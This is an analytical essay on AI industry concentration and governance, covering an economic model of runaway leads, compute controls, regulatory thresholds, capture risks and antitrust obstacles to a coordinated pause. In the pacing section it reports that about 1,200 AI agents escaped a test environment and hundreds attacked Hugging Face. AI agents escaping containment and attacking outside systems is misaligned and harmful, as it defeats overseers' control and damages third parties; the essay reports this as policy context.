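A temporary lead could still become permanent if the leader's advantages in technology, customers and hardware fed one another. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND report, builds a model to find out when that happens. It follows two rival economies, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them:

- Technology: how capable each side's AI systems are.
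- Deployment: how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- Hardware: how much physical capacity each side has to run AI.
- Capital: how much other equipment and infrastructure each side has per person.

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10% ahead. The income gap combines the gap in capital, which counts for 30%, with the gaps in technology and deployment, which together count for 70%. Hardware affects income indirectly, by limiting how much AI each side can deploy.

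In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly to profits. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, only technology and deployment matter for whether the gap grows:

yearly change in technology gap = b × deployment gap − a × technology gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap

Here a and d are the rates at which the follower catches up by copying technology and adopting it. The number b measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and c measures how much better AI encourages wider use. The gaps close if

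a × d > b × c

and grow if b × c is larger. Sytsma's full condition also requires a + d to be positive, but with the values he considers this follows from the inequality.

In his "development flywheel" scenario, a and d are 0.2 and b and c are 0.9. The gaps grow because b × c (0.81) is larger than a × d (0.04). If both gaps start at 0.1, each initially grows at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07 a year and doubles in about a year. In his "scaling wall" scenario, a and d are 0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The leader's advantage fades because b × c (0.005) is smaller than a × d (0.0625). The size of the initial lead doesn't affect whether the advantage grows or fades.

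The gap can also grow if AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research and the follower can't copy the results fast enough. Better technology then makes the next improvement come sooner, so the number a is negative and the leader pulls away whatever the other values are. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

He gets four cases by varying two conditions, whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment follows profits.

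| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The lead grows if learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up | The lead grows if the leader's income buys new hardware fast enough |
| Slow investment | Same condition, but the income gap takes longer to open | Income, hardware and capital reinforce one another with a delay |

Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can also become a barrier to the other side, because the richer side can buy more of it. Let m be the strength of the link from income to hardware and e the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself. When investment is fast, the lead grows if b × m > a × (e − m). In the flywheel scenario, m is 0.1 and e is 0.2, which gives 0.09 on the left and 0.02 on the right, so the lead still grows. Slow investment delays the income gap but does not close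 it.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 trajectories of 20 years each, divided equally between fast and slow investment and between head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The lead reinforced itself in 76–80% of runs, depending on the combination, and eventually faded in the rest. The leader ended up at least 100 times richer in 39–62% of runs. A longer head start made that outcome more common but hardly changed how often the lead reinforced itself.

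The assumed ranges largely determine these figures. The rate a is drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.3, so 62.5% of the draws (0.5 ÷ 0.8) are negative and build in an intelligence explosion from the start. All of those diverge. The remaining draws must account for about 16 of the 79 percentage points of divergence on average, so roughly 44% of them diverge.

The lower limit of −0.5 rests on very uncertain assumptions. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the economy, and that the leader alone keeps a quarter of the speed-up after the follower has copied what it can. If the leader kept only 5%, the limit would be about −0.1, and the share of draws that assume an explosion would fall from 62.5% to about 25%. The evidence on open-weight models casts doubt on RAND's assumption that the leader keeps a quarter. When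 followers catch up in four months, a leader probably keeps little of its advantage to itself, at least between firms.

Many of the self-reinforcing leads are also small. About 28% of all runs diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark, and in these the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. Of the 2,024 runs that did reach it, 96% had an intelligence explosion. Another 80 relied on the loop from income to hardware. Only two relied on the loop between learning and deployment alone, so user feedback, a major focus of the debate about monopoly, was almost never enough to produce an extreme lead in this model.

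Sytsma then tested two policies a follower could use in response. He returned to every run that had reached the 100-fold gap and introduced one of the policies at the point when the leader became five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware expansion. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

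| Policy from the five-fold point | Extreme gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Extreme gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium strength | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps most when there is an explosion. In that case, strong denial that begins early prevents the extreme gap about 25% of the time, and the chance falls quickly with delay. Without an explosion, strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points, so Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than strength seems too broad. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

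The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that each economy makes a single product, that the relationships in the model stay the same for 20 years, and that nobody loses control of an AI system. It includes no trade between the two sides apart from some capital flows. Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might catch up faster as the gap widened, which would make the lead level off instead of growing without limit.

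The model compares economies and assumes that markets within each one are competitive, so it cannot show whether those markets will become concentrated. The feedback should often be weaker between labs than between countries. A struggling country has to pay for most of its hardware out of its own income, but a lab that is behind can raise money from investors or rent chips from a competitor, as Anthropic does from Google. Employees also carry ideas from one lab to another. But a lab can lose its investors much faster than a country can lose its tax base.

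### How the premise fares in each layer

The claim that leaders' advantages grow is most convincing in chip manufacturing. A factory for advanced chips takes years to build, engineers learn from every batch, and the manufacturer with the most orders can best afford the next generation of machines. TSMC's high margins and ASML's monopoly in the most advanced lithography fit this pattern. But Intel had similar advantages for decades and still fell behind TSMC in the late 2010s, after repeated problems with a new manufacturing process. TSMC then became the dominant manufacturer, so the market did not become more open.

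Chip design is easier to contest because Nvidia's biggest customers have the money and the motive to replace it. Google already trains its models on its own chips. Goldstein and Salib cite this as an example of how a large company can increase competition by moving into another layer, and they add that AMD and Intel are also trying to enter. Programmers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, so its advantage may shrink slowly. The companies most able to take business from Nvidia are also the largest owners of computing power.

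Ownership of computing power fits the premise fairly well. Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, sell services that work only on their own systems, and offer discounts for long commitments. Their profits pay for more data centres, which resembles the loop from income to hardware in RAND's model. The five largest owners' share of AI computing power has risen, as one would expect if the loop were working, but it could fall quickly if they stopped buying most of the world's new chips.

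The leading frontier labs have a much more secure advantage as a group than any one of them has alone. No lab has kept the lead for long, and nothing suggests that one is about to become impossible to catch. Narayanan and Kapur also consider a monopoly at the frontier unlikely and a sudden leap through self-improving AI highly implausible. But each new generation of models has cost more than the last, and a newcomer needs computing power that the leading labs and their partners mostly own or have already reserved. The argument requires only that few can afford to reach the frontier, which can remain true even as the lead changes hands.

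The premise looks false for models a few months behind the frontier. Many companies can offer one, and customers who do not need the best model can choose among them or run an open-weight model themselves. But the supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies that are willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then give the model away, and they might stop.

Products built on the models are not yet locked in, but they could change the most. Narayanan and Kapur want governments to act before such products become entrenched, by requiring that customers be able to move their data and switch suppliers. They note that competition authorities have mostly looked at the layers underneath. The labs may not be the winners, because Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for, at no visible extra charge, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to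 persuade the same businesses to budget for a new product.

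## How concentration shapes which rules are possible

Concentration makes some rules easier to enforce and others harder to adopt, and the policy implications of the fourth premise depend on which rules fall into each group. Inspectors can visit five frontier labs more easily than five hundred, but those five know far more about their models than the inspectors do, and governments may depend on them for economic growth and defence.

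### Computing power as a point of control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free, whereas a chip is a physical object that somebody has to make and deliver. They identify four properties that make compute governable:

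- It is detectable. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, but nobody can take back a published method.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and arithmetic operations, and check the totals that companies report.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Almost every advanced chip passes through a few firms such as TSMC and ASML, so a rule that binds those firms affects nearly all buyers.

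Only the last of these describes the structure of a market. The others would still hold if fifty countries made advanced chips, but they would be less useful, because a buyer turned away by one country could go to another.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is building powerful models, direct compute towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. Their ideas include compulsory reports on large training runs, an international register of chips, and hardware that needs several parties' permission before it starts a risky run. They disagree about which of these would be desirable and warn that control over compute could itself centralise power.

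American export controls are the most forceful use of this approach so far. In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels and of the equipment for making them. Because ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, the cooperation of one other government, the Netherlands, was enough to keep them out of China.

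The controls on chips have since loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and limited most of them to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met strict security requirements. The Trump administration withdrew the scheme that May, and in January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. A concentrated supply chain makes such restrictions possible, but whether a government uses them depends on its other aims.

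Enforcement is also weaker than the rules suggest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls give officials no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold, and don't stop a restricted buyer from renting similar chips through the cloud.

The EU AI Act relies on compute being quantifiable. Developers of models above its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

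A fixed compute threshold gradually comes to cover models well behind the frontier. Ansari reports that the compute behind the leading models has doubled about every six months. If the largest training run just met the threshold today, at that rate the largest run three years later would use 2⁶ = 64 times as much compute, and a model trained with 1.6% of that amount would fall under the same rules. The Act contains no formula for raising the threshold automatically.

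### When training compute stops measuring ability

A threshold can also miss models it should cover. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that nearly all frontier AI rules assumed that progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By January 2025, several labs were reportedly disappointed by their latest large runs and were turning to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. A model can improve this way without crossing a threshold based on training.

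Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger frontier models at programming and mathematics. Yet SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would almost certainly not have covered it, because the bill's threshold was 10²⁶ operations.

Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Labs use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and officials would have to decide whether that compute counts. They would have to decide the same for failed runs that a lab restarts and for models that keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think officials could answer such questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

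Caputo also expected that many more companies might reach the frontier if pretraining mattered less, which would leave regulators without a few obvious firms to watch. This hasn't happened so far. Reinforcement learning and reasoning also use a lot of compute, and a few labs still account for much of it. His criticism of the measure has held up better than this forecast. A regulator that counted all the compute a lab used, including for experiments and for answering customers, could still identify the largest developers.

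### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their rules would apply to any developer whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeded a set amount. If the threshold were $1 billion, a lab that spent $5 billion would be covered whether it used the money for one large training run or a thousand small experiments. The rules could then address risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging safety systems.

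This approach works best in a concentrated industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. If closely supervising each firm took 30 full-time examiners, the regulator would need 150 to 300, about the staff of a small agency. With 200 such firms, it would need 6,000.

Developers that reproduce frontier abilities at lower cost could stay below the spending trigger. If a dangerous ability spread to smaller developers within a few months, supervising the largest firms would provide early warning but not lasting control. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other rules would have a role. California's later frontier law combines the two approaches by setting a compute threshold and placing heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

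### Checking what the chips are doing

All these rules depend on numbers that companies report about themselves. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical method for verifying these numbers. He rated 20 possible mechanisms on how soon governments could use them, and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

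Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, and was 95% accurate in tests where nobody was trying to hide. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It finds 95 of the training jobs but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so 84% of its alarms are false. Inspectors could investigate 590 alarms, but the software would make more errors if developers disguised their work or split it among several cloud companies.

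A meter built into each chip would be more reliable. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread enough. If development began in April 2026, when he published his paper, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. He worries that chip manufacturing may have become less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get meters into every chip.

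The four-year estimate for deployment may be too pessimistic. If every new chip contained a meter, unmetered chips would soon be a small minority, because total capacity is growing so fast. But there would still be enough of them for some very large training runs, so a treaty would also have to deal with the old chips.

### Expertise, compliance costs and dependence

Concentration can also make rules harder to adopt, or skew them in favour of the companies they are supposed to restrain. An extreme form of this is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

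Capture can begin with expertise, because labs employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. Labs are also the only ones who can give officials access to a model before its release. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from AI Central, reports that the US government's AI safety institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many before release, using access the labs provided. The article argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

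It is reasonable to worry that labs influence evaluations of their own models, but the number of evaluations doesn't show that any lab has influenced a result. A lab that was sincerely worried about its models would also offer early access and help design the tests, since few outsiders know enough to design them. Whether the tests ever delay models from the labs that helped write them would be better evidence.

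Compliance costs can favour large firms even when officials are fully independent. If following a rule costs $20 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. Europe's data protection law offers some evidence from another industry. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted among advertising suppliers.

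AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar charge about the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories agree to safety controls they already have. If Congress later made those controls compulsory, smaller developers would have to build them from scratch.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small firms, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing companies that are not at the frontier. His position fits the view that his safety concerns are genuine, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an exempt company may grow large enough to lose its exemption. At the frontier, $20 million would add only 2% to the costs of a newcomer that spends $1 billion a year on compute. Compliance costs are therefore more likely to hurt developers just below the frontier. Developers of open-weight models could have particular difficulty, since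 they cannot monitor how people use a model once they have downloaded it.

Governments may also be reluctant to restrain firms they rely on. Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that invited frontier labs to share their models with federal evaluators but explicitly did not authorise compulsory licences. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

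Three months later, the heads of leading labs were asking for stricter rules and the president was refusing, which would be unusual in a case of regulatory capture. The government seems to have been protecting the country's position against China more than giving the companies what they asked for, and it might have done the same if the United States had a hundred small labs.

Concentration probably makes penalising any one company more disruptive. OpenAI used about 28% of the five largest labs' compute, so shutting it down would disrupt far more than closing one of a hundred equal labs. But cloud companies own most of the chips it uses, and other labs could rent them. The government's reliance on the labs has not given them immunity either. In September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and AI Central reports that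 the agency plans to compel executives to testify.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

The labs' campaign to slow down together is the clearest example of concentration both helping and hindering the same policy. Each lab may want a slower pace but be afraid to slow down alone. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 3 to each of two labs, and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the lab that races gets 4. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. An agreement that both could trust would solve the problem.

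An agreement that depends on every lab keeping its word is more likely to hold when there are few labs. If each lab independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five labs (0.95⁵) but only 8% with fifty.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described four versions of the idea several years ago. In the simplest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure when tests find dangerous capabilities. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses. The paper already identified antitrust law, which protects competition, as a serious obstacle.

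Labs had the same concern. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had asked regulators which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit. By June 2026 Anthropic was openly discussing a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that risk prevention could catch up with capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He was worried about AI speeding up its own development and about an incident in July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

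Amodei proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common limits. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to meet agreed safety standards before its developer went further. Amodei acknowledged that this step might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Third, governments, including non-democratic ones, would reach an international agreement.

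Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

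#### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning they won't consider any justification. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms.

A promise to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output. Holland & Knight advise that labs would face much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. In an especially relevant Supreme Court case from 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let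 competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

On 18 September, four AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in San Francisco. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) explains their theory that Amodei's essay was an offer and his competitors' public messages were the acceptance. The court had not decided the case by 19 November. The theory seems weak, since praising an essay doesn't commit a company to any particular limit or date, but the suit shows why the labs' lawyers might want more protection.

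#### Objections to an exemption

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

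Other officials argue that the labs don't need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with concerns. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement assuring companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks.

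This is a good answer for labs that want to exchange test results or warn one another about attacks. But the 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which Amodei most wants. A cartel would want these agreements too, because if every leading lab agreed to train less, each could cut its spending without losing customers to the others. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the cartel charge and questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

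In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar David Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he criticises Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas a lab can ignore an evaluator it has invited in. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

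Agency guidance could be a compromise. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as prompt letters from the Justice Department on specific plans. General guidance is currently lacking because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026.

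New guidelines might not help the leading labs much. AI Central reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, recommended a threshold of 25% of the market for research partnerships. If the threshold applied to the partners' combined share, and regulators measured the market by the five largest American labs' compute, even the two smallest, Meta and xAI, would exceed it with 26%. Their share would be smaller if regulators defined the market more broadly. Regulators therefore have the most reason to distrust an agreement among the few labs that could make a slowdown effective.

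#### From private agreement to public law

On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models (Grande 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). These pauses are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because a lab that pauses alone gives its competitors a chance to overtake it. They are not conclusive, since a lab might also pause to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity.

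Amodei's second essay puts more emphasis on legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the essay's five principles, which include compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. This resembles the fourth version in *Coordinated Pausing*. If Congress sets the limit, the labs don't have to agree on one among themselves, which largely removes the antitrust problem.

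The president has already rejected a slowdown, and China's reaction was also hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run *Global Times* describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### Koonin's three constraints

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks any workable policy has to accept limits that good design cannot remove. He doesn't dispute that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring or medicine. His argument concerns the development of more capable systems, where he sees three constraints:

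- Verification: inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre that trains AI looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.
- Self-interest: countries abandon agreements that become expensive, and the military value of AI makes restraint more expensive than cutting greenhouse gas emissions.
- Lost benefits: limits on AI would delay better medicines, forecasts and software, so patients, farmers and programmers would join the companies in opposing them.

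Sastry and colleagues appear to disagree with Koonin about verification mostly because the two sources describe developers of different sizes. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion weights trained on rented chips. Training it on 15 trillion pieces of text would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). A thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, could finish in six months without attracting much attention. The trillion-weight model described at the beginning would take almost five years on the same chips, so its developer needs tens of thousands of them and a site that is hard to hide.

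Koonin is therefore probably right about models some way behind the frontier, but too pessimistic about the frontier itself. Verification is the constraint that depends most on market structure, and it would be much harder in an industry of many small labs than in a concentrated one.

The same applies to his warning that a lab could move abroad if it found supervision intolerable. A small lab with rented chips could do so quite easily, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend on enormous amounts of computing power that would be hard to replace elsewhere. American companies own this computing power, and much of it is in the United States.

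National self-interest would constrain policy however many labs there were, because it comes from rivalry between states. Concentration both helps and hinders international agreement. A first agreement might need only the United States and China, whose labs release nearly all frontier models, whereas a climate agreement needs almost every country. But each has more to lose if the other cheats. Koonin also doubts that outsiders could verify compliance in an authoritarian state.

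The benefits of AI would also attract supporters whether few or many labs provided them. Koonin's argument is more persuasive against a permanent limit than against pacing, which would delay new models but let people keep using existing ones. Pacing would still face some political difficulty, since a patient waiting for a drug might consider a year's delay unacceptable.

Koonin recommends policies he thinks can survive all three constraints. Labs would keep detailed safety records for a government body to inspect, and governments would invest in defences against AI-enabled attacks. International agreements would cover only narrow dangers, such as AI systems that design biological weapons. He also wants the United States to treat its lead in frontier AI as a goal in itself. That could make the records less useful, because a government committed to that lead would be reluctant to penalise the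 few companies that hold it, even if its inspectors found problems.

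## Whether a purely market outcome is ruled out

The fifth premise is that a purely market outcome needs conditions that the present structure excludes. Whether this is true depends mainly on what "purely market" means. People use it in at least three ways:

- **A rule-free market:** governments make no rules specifically for AI. Labs still have to obey general laws, such as those against fraud.
- **Private ownership under ordinary law:** investors own the labs, and the state treats them like other large companies. It may regulate their safety, as it does with airlines, but it doesn't own them or decide what they build.
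- **An open market:** new firms can reach the frontier, and customers can switch to them.

A country can have one of these without the others. An unregulated monopoly is rule-free but not open, and a government could impose strict safety rules on an open market of fifty competing labs.

### A market without AI rules

A purely market outcome would require legislatures to leave AI unregulated, and several have already passed laws regulating it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with $40 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.2 billion. California's frontier law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents within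 72 hours. Illinois has approved its own rules in SB 315.

The US government has preferred voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks: controls on each model, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. The accord has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, and their companies own about 30% of the world's AI compute.

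The AI accord that Trump and industry leaders signed is weak evidence against a rule-free market, because companies can make voluntary promises in such a market too. It says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

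The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from certain broadband funds. But in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

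Two states have already retreated. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on giving notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado did so before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

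The European Union has few frontier AI labs but stricter rules than the United States, which has most of the labs and no comprehensive federal AI law. If concentration made AI rules unavoidable, the strictest rules would likely be where the leading labs are. The differences look more like political choices than consequences of market structure.

Those choices may be about to change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). As first written, the leading House bill on frontier AI would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors now wants it to set a national minimum, which would leave stricter state rules in place. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a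 full Senate, so Trump can still block a bill unless enough Republicans support it.

Even industry representatives no longer argue for having no rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate between a Utah legislator, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate. They disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws, but all three wanted more oversight of AI.

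A rule-free market would also last only as long as no incident was serious enough to produce binding rules. If the chance of such an incident were 20% each year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The 20% is illustrative and may be too high for the federal government, which responded to this year's incidents with a voluntary accord.

A state can also control AI informally. A 2025 forum post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, imagines two officials visiting each leading lab and politely asking to follow its progress. They need no new law, because the lab knows the government could do much more under existing export and security laws. The scenario is a guess by someone who admits to having no expertise in law or government, but it is a good reason not to treat the lack of an AI statute as proof that the state is leaving the outcome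 to the market.

### Whether a new firm can still enter

A newcomer to the frontier has to raise money, obtain chips, hire researchers and win customers. The best evidence that this can be done is xAI, which started in 2023 and was using the equivalent of 620,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the same amount of compute would cost

620,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $10.9 billion a year.

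Investors can supply that much money. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised more than $150 billion when they listed in 2026. The newcomer would need about 3% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

However, xAI was an unusual start-up because its founder, Elon Musk, was already among the richest people in the world. If only people that rich can enter, the frontier is open in an economist's sense, but this will not reassure anyone who worries about who controls AI.

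Entry would become impossible if the law forbade it. Bostrom describes one version of his model in which the United States licenses a single company to develop AGI and presses other countries to ban its rivals, though he takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. Such a licence would resemble Page's Founder Process, in which the first draw determines all the later ones. No such legal bar exists today, so a new frontier lab is possible, though very expensive, and the record since 2023 suggests that newcomers on xAI's scale will be rare.

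### What private incentives do for safety

AI labs are privately owned under ordinary law today, but that might not last. A serious accident could lead a government to seize the labs, or to control them so closely that private ownership no longer meant much. How likely this is depends partly on how well the labs' own incentives lead them to protect other people.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock grant that labs have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, which would damage their reputations and bring in regulators. But they think these reasons are insufficient, because competition rewards speed and outsiders would bear much of the harm.

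Suppose a major accident would cost a lab $1 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $9 billion. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. On average, the lab would save 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million a year, so it would lose money by installing the safeguard. Even a careful lab could therefore decide against it, although installing it would save society as a whole 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million a year.

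Competition can weaken a company's safety promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped this unilateral pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may have been right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But if even a lab founded by people worried about AI risk will not promise unconditionally to pause, we should not expect voluntary pauses to do much in a close race.

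Lower barriers to entry would spread power more widely but leave each lab less able to slow down. Bostrom points out that if one company declines to build a harmful product, another may build it instead. Combining open entry with careful development therefore probably requires rules that apply to every lab.

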